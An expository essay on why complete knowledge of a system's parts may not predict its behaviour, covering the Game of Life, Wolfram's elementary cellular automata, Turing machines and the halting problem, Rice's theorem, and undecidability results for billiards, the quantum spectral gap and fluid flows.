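# Why knowing every part may not tell you what the whole will do: Turing machines, the Game of Life and living systems

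## Local rules, Turing machines and the Game of Life

An old puzzle in computer science, complexity research and the philosophy of science is that a person may know every part of a system, and the exact rule each part follows, and still have no way to tell what the whole will do except to run it. Alan Turing gave the puzzle a mathematical form in 1936 with his work on idealised computing machines. The mathematician John von Neumann gave it another around 1950, when he was looking for a system that could copy itself and, on a suggestion from his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, came up with the cellular automaton.

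A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, which all change together in steps. They follow the same local rule, which sets a cell's next state from its own state and those of its immediate neighbours. Von Neumann's design needed 29 states per cell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* surveys later work that found many surprises with only two. Joshua Epstein, who builds computer models of societies, described the attraction in 1999: "We get macro-surprises despite complete micro-knowledge." A forecast about a brain or a living cell may fail because somebody missed a part or measured it badly, but that can't explain a surprise in a cellular automaton, where every cell's state and the rule are known exactly.

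### The Game of Life

The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970. Its grid is an endless sheet of squares. Each square is live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. This is the whole rule:

- A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live.
- A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it dies.

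Every cell updates at the same moment, so live neighbours are counted in the previous generation. Small patterns are easy to work out by hand. A lone live cell has no live neighbours and dies. In a two-by-two block, each live cell has three live neighbours and no dead cell beside the block has more than two, so the block never changes. A row of three live cells, which players call a blinker, flips between horizontal and vertical for ever.

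The glider takes a little more work. It has five live cells, marked # here:

```
 start       step 1      step 2      step 3      step 4
. # . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .
. . # .     # . # .     . . # .     . # . .     . . # .
# # # .     . # # .     # . # .     . . # #     . . . #
. . . .     . # . .     . # # .     . # # .     . # # #
```

The table below gives the number of live neighbours that caused each cell to change. Each entry lists the cell's row from the top, then its column from the left, with the neighbour count after the colon.

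| Step | Cells that die | Cells that stay live | Cells that become live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,2): 1; (3,1): 1 | (2,3): 3; (3,2): 3; (3,3): 2 | (2,1): 3; (4,2): 3 |
| 2 | (2,1): 1; (3,2): 4 | (2,3): 2; (3,3): 3; (4,2): 2 | (3,1): 3; (4,3): 3 |
| 3 | (2,3): 1; (3,1): 1 | (3,3): 3; (4,2): 3; (4,3): 2 | (2,2): 3; (3,4): 3 |
| 4 | (2,2): 1; (3,3): 4 | (3,4): 2; (4,2): 2; (4,3): 3 | (2,3): 3; (4,4): 3 |

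After four steps the glider returns to its starting shape, one square further down and one further right. No cell has moved, since cells only switch between live and dead, and the rule contains nothing about motion. Once somebody has worked out these four steps, they can predict where the glider will be on an otherwise empty grid after any number of steps, without simulating them. After a million steps, it will be 250,000 squares further down and 250,000 further right.

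Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, behaves very differently. It is a vertical line of three cells with one more attached to the left of the middle cell and one to the right of the top cell. It grows, scatters debris and throws off gliders. According to the philosopher Mark Bedau in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to let the game play. The growth does stop, and after 1103 steps the pattern has settled into blocks, blinkers and other small remnants. Apart from the escaping gliders, these fit into a region of 51 by 109 cells.

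### Elementary rules and their numbers

Some cellular automata are simpler than Life. The elementary ones have a single row of cells, each either 0 or 1, and a cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of the cells to its left and right. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who began surveying these rules in the early 1980s, gave each of them a number from 0 to 255. In the scheme that Wolfram describes in *More Cellular Automata*, one lists the eight patterns from 111 down to 000, reads the eight new states as a single binary number and converts it to ordinary decimal. Rule 30 comes out like this:

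| Left, centre, right | New state of centre cell | Place value | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 128 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 011 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 010 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 001 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column sums to 30. The number is therefore more than a label, because anyone who has it can write out the rule.

Started from a single 1 in a row of 0s, with each new row printed under the last, rule 30 begins as follows:

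```
. . . . . # . . . . .
. . . . # # # . . . .
. . . # # . . # . . .
. . # # . # # # # . .
. # # . . # . . . # .
# # . # # # # . # # #
```

Further down the picture, stripes run along the left side and most of the rest looks random. Wolfram first made it on 1 June 1984. In *Picture This*, he recalls that it contradicted what he expected from science and engineering, where he thought a complex result needed a complex procedure.

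Rule 90 sets a cell to 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and to 0 otherwise. From the same starting row, it produces a regular pattern of nested triangles that can be described by a formula. Row *n* of the pattern is row *n* of Pascal's triangle, with each odd number replaced by 1 and each even number by 0, spread over every second cell.

### Turing machines

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape, divided into squares, on which it reads and writes symbols. At any moment the machine is in one of finitely many states and its head is over one square. The state and the symbol on that square determine the instruction, which gives a symbol to write, a direction to move (one square left or right) and the next state. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which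 some entries in the table may be empty, and a machine halts when it reaches one.

Here is a machine with two states, A and B, and two symbols, 0 and 1:

| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | empty: halt |

It starts in state A on a tape full of 0s. If the starting square is number 0, with negative numbers to its left, the run goes like this:

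| Step | State | Square | Reads | Does | Squares −2 to 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | writes 1, moves right, goes to B | 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0 | writes 1, moves left, goes to A | 0 0 1 1 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 1 | writes 1, moves left, goes to B | 0 0 1 1 |
| 4 | B | −1 | 0 | writes 1, moves left, goes to A | 0 1 1 1 |
| 5 | A | −2 | 0 | writes 1, moves right, goes to B | 1 1 1 1 |
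| 6 | B | −1 | 1 | halts | 1 1 1 1 |

The machine takes six steps, counting the halt as a step, as Blanchard and colleagues do. No two-state, two-symbol machine that halts from a blank tape runs for longer. Many others never halt. If A's first instruction were "write 0, move right, stay in A", the head would obviously move right for ever. With more states, a quick look is no longer enough to tell whether a machine halts, and by five states some machines need a proof of their own.

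Turing also described a machine that can simulate any other Turing machine. Mathematicians call a system universal if, with a suitable starting state, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. The Game of Life is universal. A stream of gliders can carry a message, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0, and colliding gliders can destroy each other or produce new ones. Conway proved that these collisions, together with patterns that emit gliders and patterns that absorb them, are enough to build a general-purpose computer. Paul Rendell later built a working Turing machine inside Life.

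### What "unpredictable" can mean

All of these systems are fully known, and people call many of them unpredictable. They mean different things by it.

No procedure can correctly determine, for every starting pattern in Life, whether the pattern will eventually die out. If a pattern will die out, running it eventually shows this. If it won't, running it may never settle the question, because a pattern that has survived a million steps might still die at the next one. Since Life is universal, a procedure that always gave the right answer would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given Turing machine, started on a given tape, ever stops. Turing proved that no single procedure answers that question correctly in every case, so both classes of questions are undecidable.

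Undecidability is a property of a whole class of questions, not of any single question in it. The question about the R pentomino has an answer, as does the one about the two-state machine above. The theorem does not identify which patterns are hard, and it does not rule out methods that work on a great many patterns.

Filling in the rows always gives the state of rule 30's centre cell after *n* steps, but it means computing roughly *n*² cells, or about a trillion for the millionth row. For rule 90, the link to Pascal's triangle gives the centre cell's state with almost no work. That link is a shortcut, a way to get the state after *n* steps with much less work than carrying out the *n* steps. Wolfram calls a system without a shortcut computationally irreducible, though formal definitions of the term differ. Bedau points out that a calculator many orders of magnitude faster than any human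 would still have to go through every step of such a system, though it would finish sooner.

Failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists, and an unsolved problem is not necessarily undecidable. For example, Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reported that the centre column of Rule 30 does not start to repeat within the first billion steps, and offered a prize for settling whether it ever does. Undecidability has no bearing on this problem because it is a single question about one sequence, and a good enough idea could settle it.

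Other systems reach an answer quickly, but their success is hard to explain. One task for a one-dimensional automaton is to turn every cell white if the starting row has more white cells than black, and every cell black if it has more black. This is difficult because each cell has access to only a few neighbours, and a 1995 proof rules out a perfect solution. James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell used a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates candidate rules and keeps the better ones, to find a rule that often succeeds. In one run this rule, φ17083, had classified the row correctly by step 250. Its whole table could be inspected, but the entries gave little hint of how it worked. Crutchfield and Mitchell learned more by filtering out the uniform regions of the picture and following the boundaries between them. These boundaries travel and collide like particles, five stable kinds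 and one unstable, and the collisions combine information from distant parts of the row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the particle account also lets one predict the result without stepping through every cell. A shortcut therefore existed before anyone could explain the rule, and people can sometimes find such explanations.

How predictable such a system is depends a good deal on what one is trying to predict. Bedau compares Life with a variant in which a cell is live at the next step if exactly two of its neighbours are live now, and dead otherwise. Almost any starting pattern in this variant grows into a disorderly mass that spreads over the whole grid. Anyone who has watched a few runs can confidently forecast the spread, but not which cells will be live at step 500. Bedau adds that the forecast rests on experience with earlier runs, not on a derivation from the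 rule.

Chaos is a different problem from the lack of a shortcut. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow until they ruin the forecast. Rule 30 has this property ("Small perturbations always grow", as Wolfram puts it in *A New Kind of Science and the Future of Mathematics*), and the table above shows why. Any two patterns that differ only in their left cell, such as 111 and 011, lead to opposite new states. If a single cell starts out wrong, its right-hand neighbour is therefore wrong one step later, then the next cell along, and so on without end. But somebody who runs rule 30 from a single 1 knows the start exactly, so there is no error to grow, and they still have to fill in the rows. Rule 90 also spreads errors, in both directions at one cell per step, yet a formula gives every future row from an exact start. Better measurement can therefore help with chaos, but it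 can't supply a missing shortcut.

Undecidability, the lack of a shortcut and the lack of an explanation can all persist when there is nothing left to measure. Ignorance of the parts is a different problem, because a biologist who does not know how fast a reaction runs can, at least in principle, measure it. In living systems these problems occur together, and a failed prediction is not enough by itself to identify which one caused the failure.

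Philosophers discuss much of this under the heading of emergence. Weak emergence is large-scale behaviour that follows from the parts and their rules, but that one can derive only by simulation or something as laborious. Bedau's example is the end of the R pentomino's growth. Strong emergence is large-scale behaviour that does not follow from the parts and the laws governing them, so that even someone with complete knowledge of both and unlimited computing power could not derive it. Whether anything in nature is strongly emergent is disputed, and Bedau sees no sign of it in current science. His example of weak emergence is less secure than he makes it sound, because his definition requires that no derivation shorter than simulation exists, even an undiscovered one, and he asserts this for the R pentomino without proving it.

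The evidence on these questions takes several forms. A mathematical proof covers every case of its question, but for idealised systems. An exhaustive search can settle every machine up to a certain size, leaving larger ones open. Computer experiments show how well particular methods predict particular automata, but a better method may exist even when those fail. Models built from known parts, and laboratory work on tissue, molecules and bacteria, bear on life itself, but their data are never complete, and it is harder to say why a prediction went wrong.

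## Proofs that no method predicts every system

### The halting problem

No program can work out for every Turing machine whether it will halt, even though each machine's table of instructions describes it completely. The proof is short, and it covers every program that anyone could write, not only the ones that people have tried.

It relies on the fact that a program is a string of symbols, which another program can take as input. A program can even take its own text as input. The modern version, as Hamkins and Nenu (2024) set it out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, runs as follows:

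1. Suppose that somebody has written a halting tester. It takes any program and any input, and after a finite time it returns "halts" or "runs for ever". It is never wrong.
2. Write a new program, q, with the tester as one of its parts. When q receives a program p, it uses the tester to find out whether p halts on p's own text.
3. If the tester returns "halts", q goes into an endless loop. If the tester returns "runs for ever", q halts at once.
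4. Now run q on its own text. If the tester returns "halts" for this case, q loops for ever. If it returns "runs for ever", q halts. The tester is wrong either way, which contradicts the first step.

A faster computer would not help, because the first step already allows the tester any finite amount of time and memory.

A tester can exist that never gives a wrong answer but sometimes runs for ever without giving one. If we build q from this tester in the same way and run q on its own text, either answer from the tester would be wrong, so it gives none, and q waits for ever. Anyone who trusts that the tester is never wrong can therefore work out that q doesn't halt here, even though the tester never gives that answer. They can add this case to the tester by hand, but the improved tester has a new q. Every correct tester fails to give an answer for some machine, but the argument does not produce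 a single machine that defeats them all.

Turing's 1936 paper does not contain this proof, though people usually credit it. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" never appears there. Turing's machines were meant to run for ever, printing the digits of a number, and he called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many. He proved that no procedure can identify the circle-free machines. If one could, we could list them all and build a machine whose first digit differs from the first digit of machine 1, whose second digit differs from the second digit of machine 2, and so on. The new machine would be circle-free but would differ from every machine on the list, which is impossible if the list is complete. Turing went on to prove that no procedure can tell whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol. This is essentially the halting problem, since anyone can alter a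 machine so that it stops when it prints the symbol. Stephen Kleene published the halting version in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to credit Turing, with that qualification.

If a machine halts or enters a repeating loop, in which the same state, tape and head position recur, running it will eventually reveal this. The difficulty lies entirely with machines that run for ever without repeating themselves, a point that matters later for finite systems. One such machine searches for larger and larger pairs of twin primes (primes that differ by two) and prints a digit for each pair. If there were only finitely many pairs, it would one day print its last digit and keep searching, and nothing in its behaviour would show that no more digits were coming.

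### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that the limit on predicting halting also applies to many other questions about programs. His theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

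No method can tell, for every program, whether it squares every number. For any machine M and input x, one can write a program that receives a number n, runs M on x, discards the result and then outputs n². This program squares every number if M halts on x, and otherwise never outputs anything. A reliable test for squaring would therefore also tell whether M halts on x, which no method can do for every M and x. The same argument works for any other property that a program with no output lacks, with the squaring step replaced by a program that has the property. If a program with no output has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property.

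Rice's theorem covers nearly everything a user would want to know about a program's results, including whether it does the job its author intended. It doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as how many instructions it has, or whether a program runs for more than a thousand steps on a given input, which anyone can settle by running it for that long. Programmers do prove that particular programs are correct, but the theorem rules out a procedure that would decide, for every program, whether it is correct.

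### A computer made of gliders

The proof that no procedure can determine which Life patterns die out needs a method for turning any Turing machine and tape into a starting pattern that dies out if and only if the machine halts. Elwyn Berlekamp, Conway and Richard Guy described one in their 1982 book *Winning Ways for Your Mathematical Plays*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the construction needs wires, a clock, logic gates and storage.

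Streams of gliders serve as the wires, and the clock is a glider gun, a pattern that fires a new glider at regular intervals. The gates need only one kind of collision, in which two well-timed gliders meet at right angles and destroy each other. Aim a gun's unbroken stream across an incoming stream, A. Where A has a glider, that glider and the gun's glider both vanish. Where A has a gap, the gun's glider gets through. Beyond the crossing, the gun's stream therefore has a glider wherever A had none, which makes it a NOT gate. Now let this stream cross another incoming stream, B:

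| A | B | Gun's stream after crossing A | B's stream after crossing the gun's |
|---|---|---|---|
| glider | glider | gap | glider |
| glider | gap | gap | gap |
| gap | glider | glider | gap |
| gap | gap | glider | gap |

The last column has a glider only where both A and B had one, so the arrangement is an AND gate. Small stable patterns called eaters absorb any leftover gliders. Engineers can build every logic circuit from NOT and AND gates.

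Storage is harder, because a circuit of fixed size holds a fixed number of bits and a Turing machine's tape has no limit. Conway's design stores a number as the distance between a two-by-two block and the rest of the machine. One group of gliders pushes the block further away and another pulls it back. The distance can grow without limit, and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky had already shown that a few such counters can replace a tape.

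A halted computer would still leave guns and eaters on the grid, so the pattern would not have died out. The design therefore includes gliders that destroy the whole machine once it halts. A procedure that could determine which patterns die out could then also determine which Turing machines halt. The proof doesn't require anyone to build the pattern, but Rendell built a Turing machine in the Game of Life that people can watch run. With a fixed length of tape, such a pattern would not be a true Turing machine, but Rendell later added parts that keep building more tape.

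### Rule 110

Life has a plane in which signals can travel around each other. Elementary rules have a single row, so it is more surprising that one of them is universal. This is rule 110:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New state of centre cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Wolfram suspected in 1985 that Rule 110 was universal. According to MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, he set out to prove this in 1991, and his assistant Matthew Cook found the main elements of a proof in 1994. Cook published the proof in 2004 in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*.

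Cook did not build logic gates. He used a very simple kind of computer called a cyclic tag system, which has a word made of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of strings called appendants. At each step, the system removes the first symbol of the word. If that symbol was 1, the system adds the current appendant to the end of the word, and if it was 0, it adds nothing. It then moves on to the next appendant in the list, returning to the top after the last. The system halts if the word becomes empty. With the appendants 111 and 0 and the starting word 1, the first steps are:

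| Step | Word before | Symbol removed | Current appendant | Word after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 111 | 1 | 0 | 110 |
| 3 | 110 | 1 | 111 | 10111 |
| 4 | 10111 | 1 | 0 | 01110 |
| 5 | 01110 | 0 | 111 (skipped) | 1110 |
| 6 | 1110 | 1 | 0 | 1100 |

With a suitable list of appendants, such a system can imitate any Turing machine. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) turns Cook's argument into an algorithm that converts a Turing machine into a tag system, then into a closely related cyclic tag system, and finally into a starting row for rule 110.

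Rule 110 also has gliders, small disturbances that travel through a repeating background. Groups of them represent the parts of the tag system. The symbols of the word sit in the middle of the row, while appendants keep arriving from the right, each behind a "leader" glider. When a leader reaches the next symbol of the word, the collision erases the symbol and either lets the appendant through, if the symbol was a 1, or destroys it, if the symbol was a 0. An appendant that gets through crosses the rest of the word and meets gliders from the left, called ossifiers, which turn it into new stationary symbols at the far end. Much of the work in the proof was spacing the gliders so that every collision has the intended result.

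The result requires a starting row with one infinitely repeating pattern on the left and a different one on the right, a condition that popular accounts often leave out. These patterns keep the procession of appendants and the supply of ossifiers from running out. According to Esolang's wiki page *Rule 110*, nobody knows whether the rule is universal from a start without these patterns. Cook's proof shows that no procedure can tell, for every row of the kind he uses, whether a given glider will ever appear, but it does not establish this for rule 110 started from a single 1.

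### A particle as a Turing machine

Conway invented Life, and rule 110 is one of 256 tables that Wolfram examined, but undecidable questions may also arise in the models that physicists use for real matter. Cristopher Moore argued in 1990 that they do, even for one particle moving through a three-dimensional landscape of forces. Such a particle can imitate a Turing machine, so questions about its long-term path are undecidable even if we know exactly where it starts.

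A particle has no tape, so its position has to encode all the symbols. Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, describe Moore's encoding. Each 0 on the tape becomes the digit 0, each 1 becomes the digit 2, and the digits form two numbers in base 3. The square under the head and those to its right give the coordinate *y*, and the squares to the left, read outwards from the head, give *x*.

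For example, suppose the head's square and the two after it hold 1, 0, 1, the square to the left holds 1, and the rest of the tape holds 0s. Then *y* is 0.202 in base 3, or 20/27, and *x* is 0.2, or 2/3. If the head moves one square to the right, the leading digit of *y* moves to the front of *x*, so *y* becomes 2/9 and *x* becomes 8/9. This move replaces *y* with 3*y* − 2 and *x* with (*x* + 2)/3. Moving the head therefore amounts to stretching in one direction and squeezing in the other, which mechanical systems can do.

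Cardona and colleagues warn against an encoding that already contains the answer. For example, a starting number could have a digit for each future step of a machine, 0 while it is running and 1 once it has halted. Reading the digits in order would then appear to compute whether the machine halts, but nobody can write that number down without already knowing whether it does. A fair encoding must be one that a person can work out from the machine's instructions and its starting tape.

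Moore suggested that a particle bouncing between walls in three dimensions could compute, but he doubted that two dimensions would be enough. Miranda and Ramos (2025) proved in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* that two are enough, with one particle, fixed walls and ordinary reflection. Curved walls shift the encoded tape, and walls with a fine zigzag profile read and write its symbols. Miranda and Ramos use a reversible Turing machine, in which each configuration has at most one predecessor, and ensure that it never re-enters its starting state. If the machine halts, the particle hits a wall head-on and retraces its path, so its motion is periodic; otherwise, the path never closes. Therefore, no procedure can tell, for every starting point on this billiard table, whether the particle's motion is periodic.

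The table is bounded, so the construction relies on infinitely fine detail in its walls. When the machine's head is *k* squares to the right of its starting point, the particle must strike one of 2²ᵏ separate stretches of wall, each 3⁻⁽³ᵏ⁺²⁾ units wide. At *k* = 10, there are more than a million stretches, and if the unit were a metre, each would be narrower than a proton. Miranda and Ramos suggest that similar limits may affect predictions about planets that pass close to each other, but they present this as an analogy and have not proved it for any planetary system.

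### The spectral gap

A more practical question, for physicists who study materials, is whether a quantum system has a spectral gap, which is a gap between its lowest possible energy and the next energy level. Materials with a gap behave very differently at low temperatures from materials without one, and some phase transitions occur where the gap closes. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that no procedure can determine for every system, from a description of how neighbouring particles interact, whether it has a gap.

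Their systems are square grids of particles in which every particle interacts with its neighbours in the same way. These interactions are completely known, like the rule of a cellular automaton. There is one system for each whole number *n*. If a certain universal Turing machine halts on input *n*, the system has a gap of at least 1 when the grid is large enough. If the machine doesn't halt, the energy levels above the ground state become continuous as the grid grows without limit, leaving no gap.

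The construction has to turn a process in time into a property of a motionless state. It does so in stages:

- Richard Feynman had described quantum systems whose ground state contains every step of a computation at once, in superposition. Cubitt and colleagues use a version for a line of particles, and they write the input *n* into the strengths of the interactions.
- They add an energy penalty for the machine's halting state, so that the lowest energy goes up if the machine halts. The penalty from a single computation fades away as the computation gets more room, however, so it would vanish in a large system.
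- To prevent this, they add a layer of interactions that imitates a set of tiles discovered by Raphael Robinson. The tiles fit together only in a pattern that never repeats and that contains squares of ever larger sizes. A copy of the computation runs along one edge of each square. If the machine halts, the number of copies that pay the penalty grows with the area of the grid, and so does the total energy.
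- Finally, they combine all this with a well-understood system that has no gap. If the machine halts, the growing energy lifts the levels of the gapless system out of the way and leaves a gap. If not, those levels stay at the bottom.

Researchers usually study large materials by computing the properties of small samples and extrapolating. This would not work for these systems, because a grid can look gapless at every size anyone has tried and then have a gap at some larger size. No procedure can compute that size in general.

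The theorem applies only in the limit of an infinitely large grid. Cubitt and colleagues call their models highly artificial. Each particle needs an enormous number of internal states, and in 2015 the team did not know whether the result would still hold if the interactions changed slightly.

Johannes Bausch, Cubitt, Angelo Lucia and Perez-Garcia extended the theorem to one-dimensional chains of particles in 2020, but the undecidability there doesn't survive every small change to the system. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) found that adding an arbitrarily small energy to one kind of particle state makes it decidable whether the chain has a gap. The 2020 construction depends on an exact cancellation of energies, which leaves the chain with very slightly lower energy when it is divided into segments, each long enough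 for the machine to halt in. The added energy outweighs this reduction on every segment above a certain length, so what the machine would do in longer segments no longer matters, and a finite calculation settles whether there is a gap.

That length is short. In the 2020 paper, the reward for a segment of *w* particles is at most 1/2 raised to the power 2ʷ (in the model's own units), so an extra energy of 10⁻³⁰ already outweighs it on segments of seven particles. No laboratory could rule out such a small disturbance, so it is hard to see how the one-dimensional result could apply to a real material. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia think the two-dimensional case is unclear. There, the rigid pattern of Robinson's tiles provides the amplification, and they know of no comparably simple change that would disrupt it.

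### Fluids that compute

Cardona and colleagues designed a steady fluid flow that carries a speck repeatedly through a disc, and the speck's position on the disc changes each time according to Moore's encoding. The speck enters a certain region if and only if a given Turing machine halts with a given output. The flow obeys the Euler equations, which describe an incompressible fluid with no viscosity. However, it takes place on a three-dimensional sphere (the three-dimensional counterpart of a ball's surface) rather than in ordinary space. They also chose the way of measuring distance inside a ring-shaped region of that sphere to suit the computation.

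Other versions are idealised in different ways. A flow that can compute exists in ordinary flat space, but according to *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) it has infinite energy and so is not physical. *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) covers flows that change with time, in a space with up to about 10³⁵ dimensions.

Viscosity slows the flow on the sphere exponentially, so a speck in the fluid only ever covers a finite length of its path, and the flow completes only finitely many steps of the computation. Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, avoided this by finding steady flows on which viscosity has no effect. They too had to reshape the space, and the change is generally not small. They acknowledge that small disturbances can still destroy the computation,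 and they leave open whether viscous flows that change with time can compute.

In all these cases the equations are standard, but mathematicians chose the walls, interactions or geometry to build a computer. The proofs are good evidence that the laws of mechanics, quantum theory and fluids do not by themselves guarantee predictability, but weak evidence about ordinary gases, magnets and rivers, which nobody has arranged in this way.

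### How far the proofs reach

Undecidability never applies to a single question, because for any single Turing machine some program correctly reports whether it halts. That program is either the one that prints "halts" or the one that prints "runs for ever", though we may not know which.

A related theorem applies to single cases. Suppose that some list of axioms never led to a false conclusion and could prove, for every machine, either that it halts or that it doesn't. A program could then test whether any machine halts by going through all possible proofs until it reached the one about that machine. Since no program can do this for every machine, any list of axioms that never leads to a false conclusion leaves some particular machines that never halt, although nobody can prove it from those axioms. Cubitt and colleagues obtain the same result for their grids, where the axioms can't settle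 whether some particular grids have a gap. They add that their methods can't identify which ones. People who study small Turing machines one at a time have found some that nobody has shown to halt or to run forever, but that is a much weaker finding than a proof that the axioms can't settle the question.

One objection appears to rule out undecidability in the real world. The proofs need an endless tape, an infinite grid or infinitely precise positions. A deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats. It therefore cannot run for ever without repeating, as the machines that cause the difficulty do.

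On a board of 20 by 20 squares with nothing beyond the edges, Life has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, because each of the 400 cells is either live or dead. Some state must therefore repeat within that many steps. One can find out whether a pattern dies out by running it until the board is empty or a state recurs. This always gives an answer, so the question is decidable.

The objection correctly rules out undecidability in the strict sense for anything with finitely many states. It doesn't apply to the billiard table, which is bounded but has infinitely many possible positions for the particle. It applies only partly to the spectral gap. Anyone with enough computing power can calculate the gap of a given finite grid, but no general method can tell from small grids what larger ones will do.

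The usual reply, that "decidable in principle" can mean very little in practice, is a weak argument about this particular board. It relies on the fact that a computer that worked through 10¹⁸ boards a second would need more than 10⁸⁴ times the age of the universe to get through 2⁴⁰⁰ of them, but that figure is an upper limit that no run can reach. An empty board and a board with one live cell both lead to an empty board, for example, so there must be other states that nothing leads to, and no run can visit every state. Most patterns on a board this small quickly settle into a few blocks and blinkers.

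A better reply is based on how the difficulty grows with the size of the system. Running a board to find out its fate may take very long, but it needs little memory, 400 bits for the cells and about 400 more to count the steps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A method is called fast if its running time also grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. A problem in PSPACE is PSPACE-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class, including working out who wins from a given position in the board game Hex on a board of any size. Deciding whether a finite cellular automaton will ever get from one given state to another is PSPACE-complete in general, because a finite automaton can imitate any computer with limited memory.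 Most computer scientists expect that no fast method exists for PSPACE-complete problems.

Unlike the halting theorem, this reply depends on an unproven conjecture. It has the same limitation as undecidability, because it covers all boards and starting patterns together and leaves open how hard any particular one is. It also concerns a system's eventual fate, which may be an astronomical number of steps away. Anyone can find the state after a million steps by carrying out a million steps, and none of these proofs establishes whether less work would be enough.

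## When stepping through is the only way to find out

For two bodies that orbit each other, physicists have formulas for the positions at any future time, so predicting a million years ahead takes hardly more work than predicting one year ahead. For three bodies they have no comparable formulas and usually calculate the motion in small time steps. They may just not have found a shortcut yet, but Wolfram argued in a 1985 paper on the limits of theoretical physics that many systems, including very simple ones, have no shortcut to find. He called such systems computationally irreducible.

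This claim rests on a looser one, the principle of computational equivalence. Wolfram proposed in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* that almost every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of any other system. If so, a scientist with a computer has no general advantage over the system they are trying to predict, and shouldn't expect to reach the outcome in fewer steps.

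The last step of that argument is weak, because two systems that can compute the same things may do so at very different speeds. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give the standard example of Turing machines with one tape and with two. Both kinds can compute the same things, but to check whether a string of *n* symbols reads the same backwards, a one-tape machine needs a number of steps that grows as *n*², while a two-tape machine needs only about *n*. The principle also leaves "obviously simple" undefined, so nobody can prove or refute it as it stands. One has to work out for each system whether it has a shortcut.

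### The shortcut for rule 90

Rule 90 adds a cell's two neighbours modulo 2, which means that an even total counts as 0 and an odd one as 1. Pascal's triangle comes from the same additions on ordinary numbers, which is why its odd and even entries match the pattern. If the start is a single black cell (a 1 in a row of 0s), the cell *x* places from the centre after *t* steps therefore has the state

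C(*t*, (*t* + *x*)/2) modulo 2,

where *x* is negative to the left of the centre and C(*t*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *t*. If *t* + *x* is odd, the cell is white. For *t* = 13 and *x* = −3, the formula gives C(13, 5) = 1287, which is odd, so the cell is black.

These numbers become enormous for large *t*, but we only need to know whether they are odd. A nineteenth-century theorem by the French mathematician Édouard Lucas shows that C(*t*, *k*) is odd exactly when, with both numbers written in binary, *t* has a 1 in every place where *k* has a 1.

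| | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *k* = 5 (for *x* = −3) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *k* = 6 (for *x* = −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The number 5 passes the test, but 6 fails it in the twos place, so the cell at *x* = −1 is white. This agrees with C(13, 6) = 1716, which is even. After a million steps, the test still involves only 20 binary digits. The cell 48,576 places to the right of the centre has *k* = 524,288, which in binary is a 1 followed by nineteen 0s. A million also has a 1 in that leading place, so the cell is black.

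This works for a reason that does not hold for rule 30. After two steps of rule 90, a cell is the sum, modulo 2, of the cell two places to its left, the cell two places to its right, and its own old state counted twice. Anything counted twice vanishes modulo 2, so two steps have the same effect as one step with neighbours two places away. By the same argument, four steps are one step with neighbours four places away, and eight steps are one with neighbours eight places away. Thirteen steps are then three jumps, of eight, four and one. A single black cell becomes eight black cells, at positions ±8 ±4 ±1, including the −3 of the example, which is −8 + 4 + 1. The jumps work from any starting row.

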